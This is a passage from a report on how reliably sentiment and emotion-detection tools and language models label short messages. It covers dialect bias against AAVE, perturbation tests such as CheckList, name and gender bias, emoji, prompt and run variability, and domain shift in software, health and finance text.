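For the AAVE speakers, the most influential feature was "done" for a completed action, as in "she done left already" (0.29). The n-word and the "-ass" ending mattered less (0.17 each). For the other human labellers, the n-word had the most influence (0.29), and for the tools it was "-ass" (0.24). The tools linked every main feature more strongly to anger and disgust than the AAVE speakers did.

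This is probably because AAVE speakers know these words often carry no hostility. Dorn and colleagues cite the linguist Arthur Spears on "augmentation", adding words to make a phrase more entertaining, as when "Get out of bed" becomes "Get your lazy behind out of bed". A tool trained mostly on rude words in quarrels will treat them as evidence of a quarrel.

This explanation fits SpanEmo better than GPT-4o-mini. The dialect features account for 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels, compared with 20% for the AAVE speakers' labels and 17% for GPT-4o-mini's. The regressions model the labels rather than the errors, so they connect swearing to false alarms only indirectly.

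#### Neighbourhoods

Dorn and colleagues also ran the cheaper tools on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the results with census data. The tools predicted more anger (r = 0.27) and less joy (r = −0.10) in neighbourhoods with more African American residents.

These correlations are weak evidence of bias. The median correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation between neighbourhoods. It includes the two small language models whose labels barely agreed with any human's, and excludes GPT-4o-mini and Latimer because they processed only 2,500 tweets. Predicted anger was more strongly correlated with the share of white residents (r = −0.51), so the pattern isn't specific to Black neighbourhoods. These correlations also can't separate a tool's errors from real differences in what people wrote about.

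### How well the Los Angeles result holds up

SpanEmo scores each emotion, and Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if it scored at least 0.05. A cut-off that low produces many false alarms. SpanEmo found 91% of the angry tweets, but about half of its anger labels were wrong. A higher cut-off would lower both of its false positive rates, but the study doesn't show whether the ratio between them would grow or shrink. The 60% is therefore a poor forecast of SpanEmo's results with a different cut-off. The gap between dialects doesn't depend on the cut-off, because GPT-4o-mini, which names emotions directly instead of scoring them, had the largest ratio of the four models.

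Three AAVE speakers is a very small group of labellers, and a single person labelled 24% of the AAVE-dense tweets. The three agreed well about anger, with a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among the other labellers and 0.31 in GoEmotions. They also tended to see more anger than the others, so using their labels for the AAVE-dense tweets should have reduced false alarms there. The choice of labellers therefore probably didn't create the gap.

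It is less clear whether Black labellers would always read AAVE differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a labeller's race did not affect toxicity ratings of AAVE posts, but people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the posts as toxic. Familiarity with the dialect may matter more than race.

#### Different amounts of anger

The most serious complication is that the AAVE-dense half of the sample appears to have contained much more anger than the other half, though the study doesn't report this. SpanEmo's precision, recall and overall false positive rate for anger (0.49, 0.91 and 37%) fit a sample with about 245 angry tweets, and the figures for GPT-4o-mini and RoBERTa give similar totals. For false positive rates of 60% and 25% to average out at 37%, about a third of the tweets without anger must have been AAVE-dense. If SpanEmo's recall was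 the same in both groups, the remaining figures for each group can be calculated from these.

| | AAVE-dense tweets | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled by people | 406 | 468 |
| Angry, according to those people | about 190 (47%) | about 55 (12%) |
| Angry tweets that SpanEmo flagged | about 175 | about 50 |
| Tweets without anger that SpanEmo flagged | about 130 | about 100 |
| Precision | about 57% | about 33% |

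SpanEmo's anger flags were more often right on AAVE-dense tweets (higher precision), even though a calm tweet in AAVE was more than twice as likely to be flagged (a higher false positive rate). Precision matters to the person who reads the flagged messages, while the false positive rate matters to the people who wrote calm ones.

The 47% figure is weak evidence about how angry AAVE speakers are. Two of the density features are swear words, so choosing high-density tweets also selects tweets with swearing, and some of those are angry. When anger is four times as common in one kind of tweet, even a well-calibrated tool will flag more of those tweets, including more of the calm ones. Part of the gap could come from this difference in how common anger is, and not from misreading the dialect. Dorn and colleagues could have separated the two by comparing calm tweets that contain the same swear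 words in both groups, but they don't report that comparison.

The main finding still holds for these tweets, as several tools of different kinds raised more false alarms for anger when the writer used AAVE. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since SpanEmo's 35-point gap has a margin of error of only about 8 points. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from grammar, swearing or the mix of tweets. The tweets are also more than a decade old, none is only a few words long, and the language models were small even for 2025.

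### The same message in two dialects

Comparing the same messages in both dialects removes the problem of unequal amounts of anger. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages of confrontation or frustration in standard English and rewrote each one in AAVE by applying nine documented rules of grammar and pronunciation, none of which adds a swear word. Nineteen language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then labelled each version as angry or not.

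All 19 models labelled the AAVE versions angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for nine. Eighteen also rated the AAVE versions toxic more often, by 9 points on average. Grammar alone can therefore make a message seem angrier to language models, including ones larger than GPT-4o-mini. The effect on perceived professionalism was far larger (77 points), which would matter to a company that scores its staff's messages for tone. Törnberg's separate test, which changed only the names in short biographies, produced much smaller differences.

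The 15 points may overstate the effect in ordinary use. The models received messages in batches of ten that mixed both dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models show more bias when they rate AAVE and standard tweets together than when they rate each alone. A help desk's tool would usually score one message at a time. All 20 messages were about conflict, so the angry label may often have been right, and the higher rate on the AAVE versions could partly reflect fewer missed cases of anger. The test shows that the models are inconsistent, but not how often they would call a friendly AAVE message angry. It also doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

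Two studies measured sentiment in real tweets. In one of them, *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models* (Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari, 2025), GPT-4o-mini translated 5,000 AAVE tweets into standard English. Four small models gave 21% to 28% of the tweets a different sentiment label after translation. In one tweet, the writer thanks God for the morning and adds "please give me the strength cuz these ppl irking my nerves". Claude 3 Haiku rated the tweet negative but the translation, in which the people are "getting on my nerves", positive.

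Some labels change because of errors in translation. In another tweet, advice not to "be such a bitch" about things became advice not to be "so difficult", which is milder in any dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) checks for this by translating 17,479 tweets into standard English and then back into AAVE. If a model gives the original and the back-translation the same label, the translation probably hasn't changed the meaning much.

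Six open models changed their label between the AAVE and standard versions for 15% to 53% of the tweets. Among the tweets that passed the translation check, the range was still 13% to 48%. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, was the least consistent, so larger models aren't necessarily more consistent. Llama also often changed its label between two AAVE versions of the same tweet, which suggests that some of its inconsistency is general instability. The percentages include changes in either direction, so they don't measure how much more negatively the models rated AAVE.

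### Other varieties of English

There is less evidence on other dialects, and it mostly concerns sentiment and sarcasm rather than anger. Song and colleagues describe a benchmark called BESSTIE. On it, models trained on English from countries where it is mainly a first language did worse on English from countries where it is a second language, especially at detecting sarcasm. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) reports that results for classifying reviews also differed between varieties, and were better on longer texts. Short messages in a less familiar variety may therefore be harder to classify because of both their length and their variety.

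*Wazobia Eval* (2026) introduces a test of emotion, sarcasm and cultural reasoning in Nigerian Pidgin, which tens of millions of people speak. It warns that models that score adequately on standard sentiment benchmarks may still miss the meaning of Pidgin messages, which often rely on indirect speech and religious expressions.

Detection can also be unreliable for groups within a single dialect who insult each other for fun. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, cites a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity detection service rated a significant number of American drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

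### What narrowed the gap

Researchers have tried changing the labels, the training and the model's internal processing. The table shows results that have both before and after figures. The last three rows give the share of tweets whose sentiment label changes between dialects, measured on a smaller test set than the one above.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling labellers the dialect (Sap and colleagues) | AAVE tweets judged offensive to someone | 42.5% | 33.1% |
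| Latimer instead of GPT-4o-mini (Dorn and colleagues) | Ratio of false positive rates for anger | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Light fine-tuning of Phi-4 (*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*) | Labels that change with dialect | 26% | 22% |
| Steering Phi-4 (same study) | Labels that change with dialect | 26% | 14% |
| Steering Llama 3.1 70B (same study) | Labels that change with dialect | 49% | 35% |

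Latimer's improvement on anger is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 875 tweets. It did somewhat better on disgust, where the ratio fell from 2.9 to 2.3, and on missed joy, where it fell from 4.0 to 3.5. Its overall F1 was slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini's (0.56 against 0.59). Tuning a model on a community's own writing is sensible, but Latimer's material came from various parts of the world and included folk tales and oral histories, which don't much resemble tweets.

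Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers take the average difference between the activations for AAVE tweets and for their standard translations, and add a multiple of it in a few chosen layers whenever the model runs. This needs no retraining, but it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services don't have. Steering reduced inconsistency in all six models but didn't eliminate it in any of them. Prompting worked less well. In the Los Angeles study, worked examples with explanations by AAVE speakers left accuracy practically unchanged.

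*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained to detect toxic text while being discouraged from relying on signs of AAVE. This substantially reduced the false positive rate on AAVE, with little loss in hate speech detection. The method could in principle be applied to anger. Another approach is to translate messages into standard English before scoring them, but this risks removing part of what the writer expressed, as the softened tweets in Hassan and colleagues' data show.

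A company can measure the gap in its own tool by having people who speak the dialect label a sample of its messages. With about 200 calm messages from each group, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the tool wrongly flags 10% of one group's messages as angry and 20% of the other's.

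## Tests that change one detail of a message

Törnberg's experiment changed the grammar of a message and kept its content. Testers can do the same with any feature they suspect of confusing a tool. They change only that feature and count how often the tool's answer changes when it shouldn't or stays the same when it should change. If "Thanks for the refund, Erin" comes out positive and "Thanks for the refund, Sharon" does not, the name must be the cause. Testers can't identify causes like this from a benchmark average. Many of these tests need no human labels, because the tester compares the tool's answers to the original and changed sentences.

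### Negation, typing errors and added text

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general procedure called CheckList. (A different Ribeiro co-wrote *SentiBench*.) For some CheckList tests, a program fills gaps in a template with words such as "love", "like", "food" and "flight" to make simple sentences with an obvious answer. Other tests alter real messages. Changing a city's name should not affect the predicted sentiment, and adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

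Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests in November 2019 on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell. They got similar results in April 2020. They also tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews. The altered messages were tweets to airlines. When a change should have had no effect, they counted a failure only if the answer changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

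| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters ("thakns") | 6% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Add a random link or username | 10% | 13% | 25% | 7% |
| Change a person's name | 2% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| Change a place name | 7% | 21% | 15% | 6% |
| Add an insult (fails if the score rises) | 1% | 35% | 5% | 13% |
| "The food is not poor." | 19% | 54% | 29% | 3% |
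| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90% | 100% | 7% |
| Neutral words between "not" and the praise | 98% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

An example from the last row is "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." The services' internal workings are not public, but they probably link a negation to an emotional word only when the two are close together and in the usual order. VADER has this limitation by design. It looks for negations before a listed word, and "but" only halves the value of "awful", so it labels the sentence about the plane negative if "awful" is the only word in that sentence on its list.

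These failures barely show up in ordinary accuracy figures. About 18% of the sentences in the film-review test set contain a negation, and a BERT classifier got 91.5% of those right, but it misclassified 85% of the sentences like the one about the plane. Most negations in real reviews are evidently easier to classify than the ones in the templates.

A failure rate also doesn't show how many of a company's own messages are affected, because the testers choose the sentences. Suppose one message in 500 is built like the sentence about the plane. A tool that always fails on such messages loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. If one message in five contains a typing error and 10% of those get a different label as a result, the errors affect 2% of all messages. The 10% failure rate would then matter more than the 100% rate, because it affects ten times as many messages. To find out how many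 of its messages are affected, the company has to count how often each construction occurs in its inbox.

The tests are quick enough to be worth running anyway. In one session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's service wrote some 30 tests and ran about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, even though they already tested the product extensively. Some tests covered hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and indirect complaints such as "I wish it was good".

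#### Language models

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on language models. GPT-4o made small changes to about 100 film-review sentences per test. Four people then checked each altered sentence and relabelled its sentiment, and the researchers dropped the sentences that had become neutral. The table gives the share of sentences where a model was right about one version and wrong about the other.

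| Change | BERT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual wording | 9% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Rewriting in Singlish (Singaporean English) | 10% | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Extra emotional word or phrase | 19% | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Negation | 23% | 17% | 17% | 18% |

Typing errors now barely affect these models, but negation still causes them trouble. Some of the negations were harder than "not good", including partial ones ("seldom") and double ones ("not unafraid"). With so few sentences, GPT-5's 17% could be anything from 11% to 25%, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Telling GPT-5 how the text had been altered did not change its result on negation.

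The extra emotional word may be the more common problem in customer service, where people often put a polite phrase into a complaint.

Small classifiers still handle negation poorly. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 200 short reviews. Typing errors changed 1.5% of its answers and synonyms changed none, but inserting a negation reversed the answer only 28.5% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the weakness, because they inserted the negations by template and expected every one to reverse the label, even though a phrase like "not terrible" is not clearly positive.

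### Names and gender

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) used this method to look for bias. Fifty teams had entered 219 systems in a competition to predict how strongly a tweet's writer felt an emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers also had every system score 8,640 sentences made from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The sentences in each pair differed only in the person mentioned, for example "my mom" or "my dad", or a first name common among African Americans or one common among European Americans.

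Of the 219 systems, 46 predicted anger.

| Anger scores | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| No consistent difference | 12 systems | 11 systems |
| Higher for women / for African American names | 21 | 28 |
| Higher for men / for European American names | 13 | 7 |

The 28 systems in the last column scored African American names higher, by about 0.008 on average. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of that size would move about 8 messages in 1,000 across any cut-off. The shift is small, but it always works against the same people. Differences within single pairs could be much larger. Across all the emotions, changing one gendered word moved a score by up to 0.34.

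In the 12 systems with no consistent gender difference, changing the gender moved anger scores by about 0.04 on average, more than twice as much as in the other systems. The changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so these systems pass a test for bias even though their scores for individual messages are more erratic. Most of them also did poorly on the real tweets.

The racial bias in most entries probably came from material that teams added to the shared training tweets, such as word lists and word representations learned from larger collections of text. A simple baseline trained only on the shared tweets instead predicted slightly more anger for European American names.

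CheckList included a cruder test that changed the identity word in sentences such as "I am a black woman." The three commercial services always labelled these sentences neutral. BERT always labelled them negative when the word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

Tests on newer models had similar results for gender. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) swapped or removed the gender in descriptions of people and asked models, including GPT-5, what the person felt. The models reproduced gender biases found in humans. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), models named anger and shame more often when answering as a man from a given country, and sadness and fear more often when answering as a woman. This shows a stereotype about imagined people, which may or may not affect how a model reads a real complaint. The test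 sentences all mention a person, but a help desk would also want to know whether the sender's name affects the score.

### Paraphrases

Rewording a message changes more than one word but should not change its sentiment. Mammar Kouadri and colleagues used a program to paraphrase texts, then measured how often a tool gave two versions of a text different labels. Because the program gets about one in five paraphrases wrong, they tested only those whose meaning stayed close to the original.

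On the airline tweets, the six tools gave contradictory results for 15% to 20% of the pairs. VADER was at the lower end of that range, and its rate on Amazon reviews was only 4%. Stanford's neural network was the least consistent overall, at 19%. Contradictions were most common when two versions shared a meaning but few words, so the results depended on the phrasing. Many of the contradictions were reversals between positive and negative, especially among the trained classifiers.

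The tools disagreed with one another more often than they individually gave inconsistent results. VADER disagreed with all five other tools on about 14% of the texts.

A tool can be consistent without being accurate, since a program that always answers "neutral" never contradicts itself. VADER was fairly consistent partly because it labelled so many texts neutral, and it was right on only about half of them. When Mammar Kouadri and colleagues gave all versions of a text the label that VADER had chosen most often for those versions, its accuracy rose by less than two points on each collection.

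People aren't perfectly consistent either. One sentence about the film *The Cockettes* appears twice in the film-review collection, with small differences in capitals and punctuation. Its human ratings, from 0 to 1, are 0.625 for one copy and 0.375 for the other, so one counts as positive and the other as negative. A tool that gave both copies the same label would be marked wrong on one of them.

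### Emoji

An emoji can be the most informative part of a short message. *FinMoji* (2026) trained a simple classifier on 400,000 posts about finance. The classifier was 75.2% accurate using only the words, 75.7% using only the emoji, and 82.4% using both. Changing one emoji could therefore easily change a tool's answer, and it is harder to judge whether the answer should change than it is with a spelling error.

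Many tools give each emoji a single sentiment value. If half of readers see an emoji as very positive and half as very negative, its average value is zero, the same as for an emoji nobody has feelings about. James, Christofilogiannis and colleagues (2026) studied 16,575 English tweets in *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* and found that emoji used in a narrower range of topics tended to have more polarised reader ratings (correlation 0.36, 95% interval 0.10 to 0.59). A single score is therefore no safer for a specialised emoji than for a general one.

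Emoji meanings also shift over time, so any fixed list of emoji values will go out of date. *From Adoption to Adaption* (2024) followed new emoji on Twitter from October 2018 to October 2019. People first used one of them mostly in negative tweets and later more often in positive ones, perhaps because its meaning changed from sadness to being moved. This evidence is a little circular because VADER supplied the sentiment scores. *Semantic Journeys* (Robertson, Liza and colleagues, 2021) covered 2012 to 2018 and found that less abstract emoji are more likely to change meaning.

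*EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2025) tested whether language models can use the surrounding text to work out what an emoji means. It kept an ambiguous sentence with an emoji fixed and changed only the context. Even the strongest models often missed the difference in meaning when the contexts differed subtly.

### The wording of the instruction

With a language model, a test can also change the instruction and keep the message the same. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis*, gave Mixtral 8x22B reviews of a London restaurant with two different instructions, one asking for a label and the other for a score from 0 to 1. Some reviews labelled negative got fairly high scores, and some labelled positive got low ones.

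Vague instructions cause much of this variation. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten bare prompts, which gave no instruction and no list of labels, with ten that gave both. The tasks included classifying sentiment in film reviews and choosing among seven emotions. Given a bare prompt, a model often continued the review instead of classifying it. Clear instructions usually raised accuracy and reduced the differences between wordings, but two of the five models did worse with them on both tasks. Adding two labelled examples per category helped most consistently. The models were small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so larger ones may vary less with wording.

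Studies of other labelling tasks give some idea of how much labels vary with wording even when the instructions are careful. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), three rewordings of a detailed instruction for labelling job tasks each left 84% to 89% of the yes-or-no labels unchanged. The sample had equal numbers of tasks at every level of the scale, so it probably contained more borderline cases than an inbox would. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) found that judgements about online discussions were broadly consistent across five wordings, though some models were more sensitive to the wording than others.

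No one seems to know how to word instructions so that a model's results stay stable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six features of the instructions given to models that grade other models' answers, and none reliably made the graders agree more. A company that rewords its instruction for detecting anger therefore can't safely compare the share of angry messages before and after the change unless it runs both versions on the same messages.

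### The same message twice

A language model may answer differently the second time even if the message is unchanged. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score one restaurant review 100 times from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. This is only one example, but any model that picks its answers at random can vary between runs. If a model gives "angry" a probability of 60% and picks its answer at random in that proportion, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. At 98%, they will disagree about 4% of the time.

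Users can avoid most of this by having the model always choose the most probable word. The probabilities still vary slightly with the hardware and with how many messages the computer processes at once. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The messages most affected are the doubtful ones, so running a message several times is a simple way to find some of them. Repeated runs won't reveal the messages that a model gets wrong every time.

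Ordinary classifiers can have a similar problem. For *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 classifiers on sentiment, emotion and news topics, then changed only the way the computer ran them. Software usually processes messages in batches and pads the shorter ones with blanks to match the longest. In classifiers built on GPT-2, an older language model, the blanks came before the text and shifted the position number of every real word. Changing the amount of padding changed about one in five of their labels. A four-word message could therefore get a different label depending on how long the other messages in its batch were.

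The BERT classifiers changed no labels in that test, and numbering only the real words stopped the GPT-2 classifiers from changing theirs. Scores were less stable than labels. With the lower-precision arithmetic that many systems use to save time, changing only the shape of the batch moved up to 57 percentage points of probability from one label to another. A company that flags messages above a fixed score should therefore also fix the precision and batch settings, because the same message could otherwise be flagged under some settings and not others.

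## Tests on text from other fields and later years

Sentiment tools can misread text from a new field because words there carry a different emotional value than in the text used to develop the tool. Researchers call this problem domain shift. A programmer who writes "I'll kill the process and restart" is about to stop a program, but if a word list gives "kill" a value of −3, VADER's formula scores the message −0.61, which is clearly negative. Similarly, a "liability" in a company's accounts is money it owes, and a "positive" test result is often bad news for the patient. Trained classifiers have the same weakness.

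### Developers' comments

Software development is the best-studied case. In *On Negative Results when using Sentiment Analysis Tools for Software Engineering Research* (2017), Jongeling, Sarkar and colleagues tested four general tools, unmodified, on comments by software developers. They used comments whose emotions four people had already labelled, and kept the 265 with consistent labels, of which 205 were neutral, 41 positive and 19 negative. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises confusing positive with negative more than confusing either with neutral.

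| Tool | Kappa with the human labels | F1 for negative comments |
|---|---|---|
| NLTK | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| SentiStrength | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Alchemy | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Stanford's neural network | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The tools agreed even less with one another. Kappa between pairs ranged from −0.14, which is worse than chance, to 0.25. These were also the easier comments to classify, since 127 others with contradictory labels had been excluded. The F1 figures are rough because they are based on 19 negative comments.

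One comment reported that the latest version of a program no longer had a memory leak (a fault that makes a program use more and more memory) and ended with "Thanks!". All four readers saw it as positive, but three tools labelled it negative and SentiStrength labelled it neutral. Another comment told someone that a developer had "committed your patch", meaning added their correction to the program. General word lists can misread both words, because "commit" has positive senses (committing one's soul to God) and "patch" has negative ones (mending a torn hole).

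Keeping only the comments on which NLTK and SentiStrength agreed raised kappa with the human labels to 0.65 but left just 138 comments. All four tools agreed on 53.

#### Findings that depended on the tool

Many researchers use these tools to compare groups of messages, where errors might cancel out. Jongeling and colleagues checked this by using a different tool to repeat two published studies of comments on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code.

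The first study used SentiStrength and found that comments were more negative on Mondays. When Jongeling and colleagues reran SentiStrength on nearly the same 60,000 comments, Monday was still more negative than some other days, though not quite the same ones. With NLTK, Monday had the least negative average of the week, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The original effect was tiny. In the SentiStrength rerun, Monday's average was less than 0.08 below that of any other day, while individual comments typically varied by about 1.8.

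The second study had found more negative emotion in discussions of security, and this result held. NLTK labelled 56% of security comments on code changes negative, compared with 47% of other comments. SentiStrength labelled 33% and 22% negative. The tools differed much more on the share of negative comments than on the gap between security and other comments. Even the gap may not reflect how the developers felt, because security discussions often use words like "attack" and "threat". NLTK agreed with a person's labels on 14 of 30 security discussions, and SentiStrength agreed on 13.

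Two tools can also produce opposite findings from the same text. Among about 368,000 bug reports from Gnome, a desktop system for Linux, positive reports appeared to take longer to resolve than negative ones when NLTK labeled them, but less time when SentiStrength did. Both results were highly significant.

#### Tools built for software text

Developers responded with tools made for this kind of text. SentiStrength-SE, for example, is SentiStrength with a word list corrected to treat words such as "support" and "default" as neutral. *A Comparison of Software Engineering Domain Specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* (Islam and Zibran, 2018) tested three such tools on comments from the issue tracker Jira, posts from the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, and code review comments. The table gives each tool's precision and recall for negative messages.

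| Tool | Jira | Stack Overflow | Code reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiStrength-SE | 71% / 78% | 73% / 78% | 50% / 35% |
| Senti4SD | 55% / 42% | 93% / 96% | 55% / 29% |
| EmoTxt | 34% / 62% | 65% / 96% | 85% / 25% |

SentiStrength-SE did best on Jira, where its developers had first evaluated it, and Senti4SD did best on Stack Overflow posts that its developers had collected. Senti4SD's scores there are probably too high, because Islam and Zibran's test probably included posts that the tool had been trained on. Their figures give an overall F1 of about 0.96, while Senti4SD's developers reported 0.87 on posts held back from training. None of the three tools had a prior connection with the code reviews, and all of them missed about two thirds or more of the negative ones.

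Software text is too broad a category for a single tool. Novielli, Calefato and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting?*, found that word lists adapted to software did better than classifiers trained on comments from a different platform. *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* repeated two earlier studies with the specialised tools and found that these tools, too, can lead to contradictory conclusions on points of detail.

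Hu, Behbahani and colleagues (2026) note in *SentTrack* that general sentiment tools perform poorly on technical text, but they still use one, VADER, to help rank about 9,000 GitHub discussions by how badly they have stalled. They limit the effect of its errors by giving negativity 35% of the weight and basing the rest on features such as whether anyone resolved the problem.

#### Language models on the same kind of text

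Language models are trained on a lot of text about software, so they should interpret phrases like "killing a process" correctly. Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026), in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, tested 18 models without training them on labelled software text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, did best overall.

| Text | Share labelled neutral by people | Macro-F1 of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
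|---|---|---|
| Developers' chat messages | none | 0.90 |
| Jira comments | none | 0.88 |
| GitHub comments | 42% | 0.73 |
| Stack Overflow posts | 38% | 0.72 |
| Opinions about programming interfaces | 69% | 0.52 |

The score drops as neutral messages become more common, as it did for older tools on ordinary tweets. On the last collection the model was 58% accurate, which is worse than labelling everything neutral. Alfayez and Binkhonain traced most errors to subjective labels and to "polar facts", which are plain statements of good or bad news. "The app crashes when I open a file" is bad news, but the writer may be calm, so knowing the vocabulary doesn't settle whether the sentence counts as negative.

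Larger models have not removed the difficulty. *Leveraging large language models for sentiment analysis in GitHub pull request discussions* (2026) compared ten of them on 8,913 messages about proposed code changes, and GPT-4o performed best. The remaining errors involved technical terms, emotionally loaded keywords, message length and missing context.

Human labels are an even weaker standard for anger. Novielli and colleagues report that the people who labelled the Jira comments agreed on anger no more than chance would predict. In *Understanding the Low Inter-Rater Agreement on Aggressiveness*, Bock, Schneider and colleagues set out to choose a tool for finding aggressive e-mails among Linux kernel developers. Between six and nine people with a software background rated each of 720 e-mails. The raters disagreed so much, even within groups of similar experience, that Bock and colleagues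 studied the disagreement instead of evaluating tools.

### Health and finance

In 2019 He and Zheng, in *How Do General-Purpose Sentiment Analyzers Perform*, ran three popular tools on general tweets and on two sets of health tweets, one about the American health reform of 2010 and one about vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Averaging their F1 scores for positive, negative and neutral gives these macro-F1 figures:

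| Tool | General tweets | Health reform | HPV vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| TextBlob | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Stanford's neural network | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

All three tools lost more than 20 points, and only VADER stayed clearly above the roughly 0.33 expected from random guessing. Some of the loss comes from phrases people wrote as single words, such as "killthebill" and "passthedamnbill", which a word list won't recognise. Other people argued in neutral language, such as "Vaccines trigger genetically modified diseases", which VADER and TextBlob both labelled neutral.

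The labels also measure whether the writer is for or against the reform or the vaccine, which is slightly different from tone. For example, the invented tweet "HPV kills, so get your daughters vaccinated" is alarming in tone but favours the vaccine. A tool that identified the tone correctly would still be marked wrong, so the table overstates how badly these tools detect emotion in health tweets.

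The best-known example of words changing value between fields comes from finance. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) applied a general word list to American companies' annual filings. Almost three quarters of the words the list counted as negative, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", were not negative in that setting. Filings are long and formal, so this result doesn't show how accurate a tool would be on short posts about shares. Mammar Kouadri and colleagues tested six tools on financial headlines, which are closer to such posts, and none did well.

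A classifier can also do worse on text from a different website, even when the subject is similar. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) tested mental-health classifiers on text from Reddit and Twitter. A BERT classifier's AUC fell from about 0.98 on the original platform to 0.65 on Reddit. AUC is the chance that a tool scores a random message with a given label above a random message without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The Reddit comments came from GoEmotions, whose labels are emotions rather than mental-health conditions, so some of the drop probably comes from matching the two sets of labels. The classifier's confidence scores were also unreliable, with a calibration error of 0.23.

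### Later years

A tool can also become outdated on the same platform. The most distinctive words in He and Zheng's dataset of tweets included "stupakpitts", after a 2009 amendment on abortion funding, and "deflategate", a 2015 scandal about under-inflated footballs. A classifier trained on these tweets would give weight to words that almost nobody used a few years later, and it would not have been trained on the words that replaced them. Words also change meaning, as emoji do.

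In LongEval, a 2023 competition, teams built systems to classify tweets as positive or negative. The organisers compared the systems' scores on tweets from the training period with their scores on tweets from later years, and found that the systems were less accurate on the later tweets. The loss of accuracy on a company's incoming messages will depend on how fast its products and customers change.

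A company can measure how much accuracy its tool has lost by labelling a random sample of messages from the period when it adopted the tool and another from the present. With about 300 messages in each sample, it has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. Without such a check, the company may mistake a decline in the tool's accuracy for a change in customers' mood. If customers adopt new slang that the tool doesn't recognise, it will label more of their complaints neutral, and customers will seem to have become less angry.

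### Labelling a few hundred local messages

Switching tools often helps little on unfamiliar text. On the code reviews, the best of the three specialised tools had an F1 of 0.41 for negative comments, and the worst had 0.38.

Training on local labels can improve results much more. Saifullah, Azmain and Hye (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering*, tested GPT-4o-mini before and after training it on about 70% of each of three collections.

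| Text | Comments used for training | Macro-F1 as supplied | Macro-F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jira | about 650 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Stack Overflow | about 1,050 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| GitHub | about 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The Jira result is the most encouraging for a company that can label only a few hundred messages, but it overstates the method's benefit. That collection has no neutral comments, so the untrained model probably lost many points by answering "neutral", which training would have taught it not to do.

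On Stack Overflow, the trained model labelled nearly every sentence negative, although 79% were neutral. The training run probably went wrong, since a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same sentences scored 0.80. Saifullah and colleagues discovered the failure only because they had kept some labelled sentences out of training, and a company should do the same.

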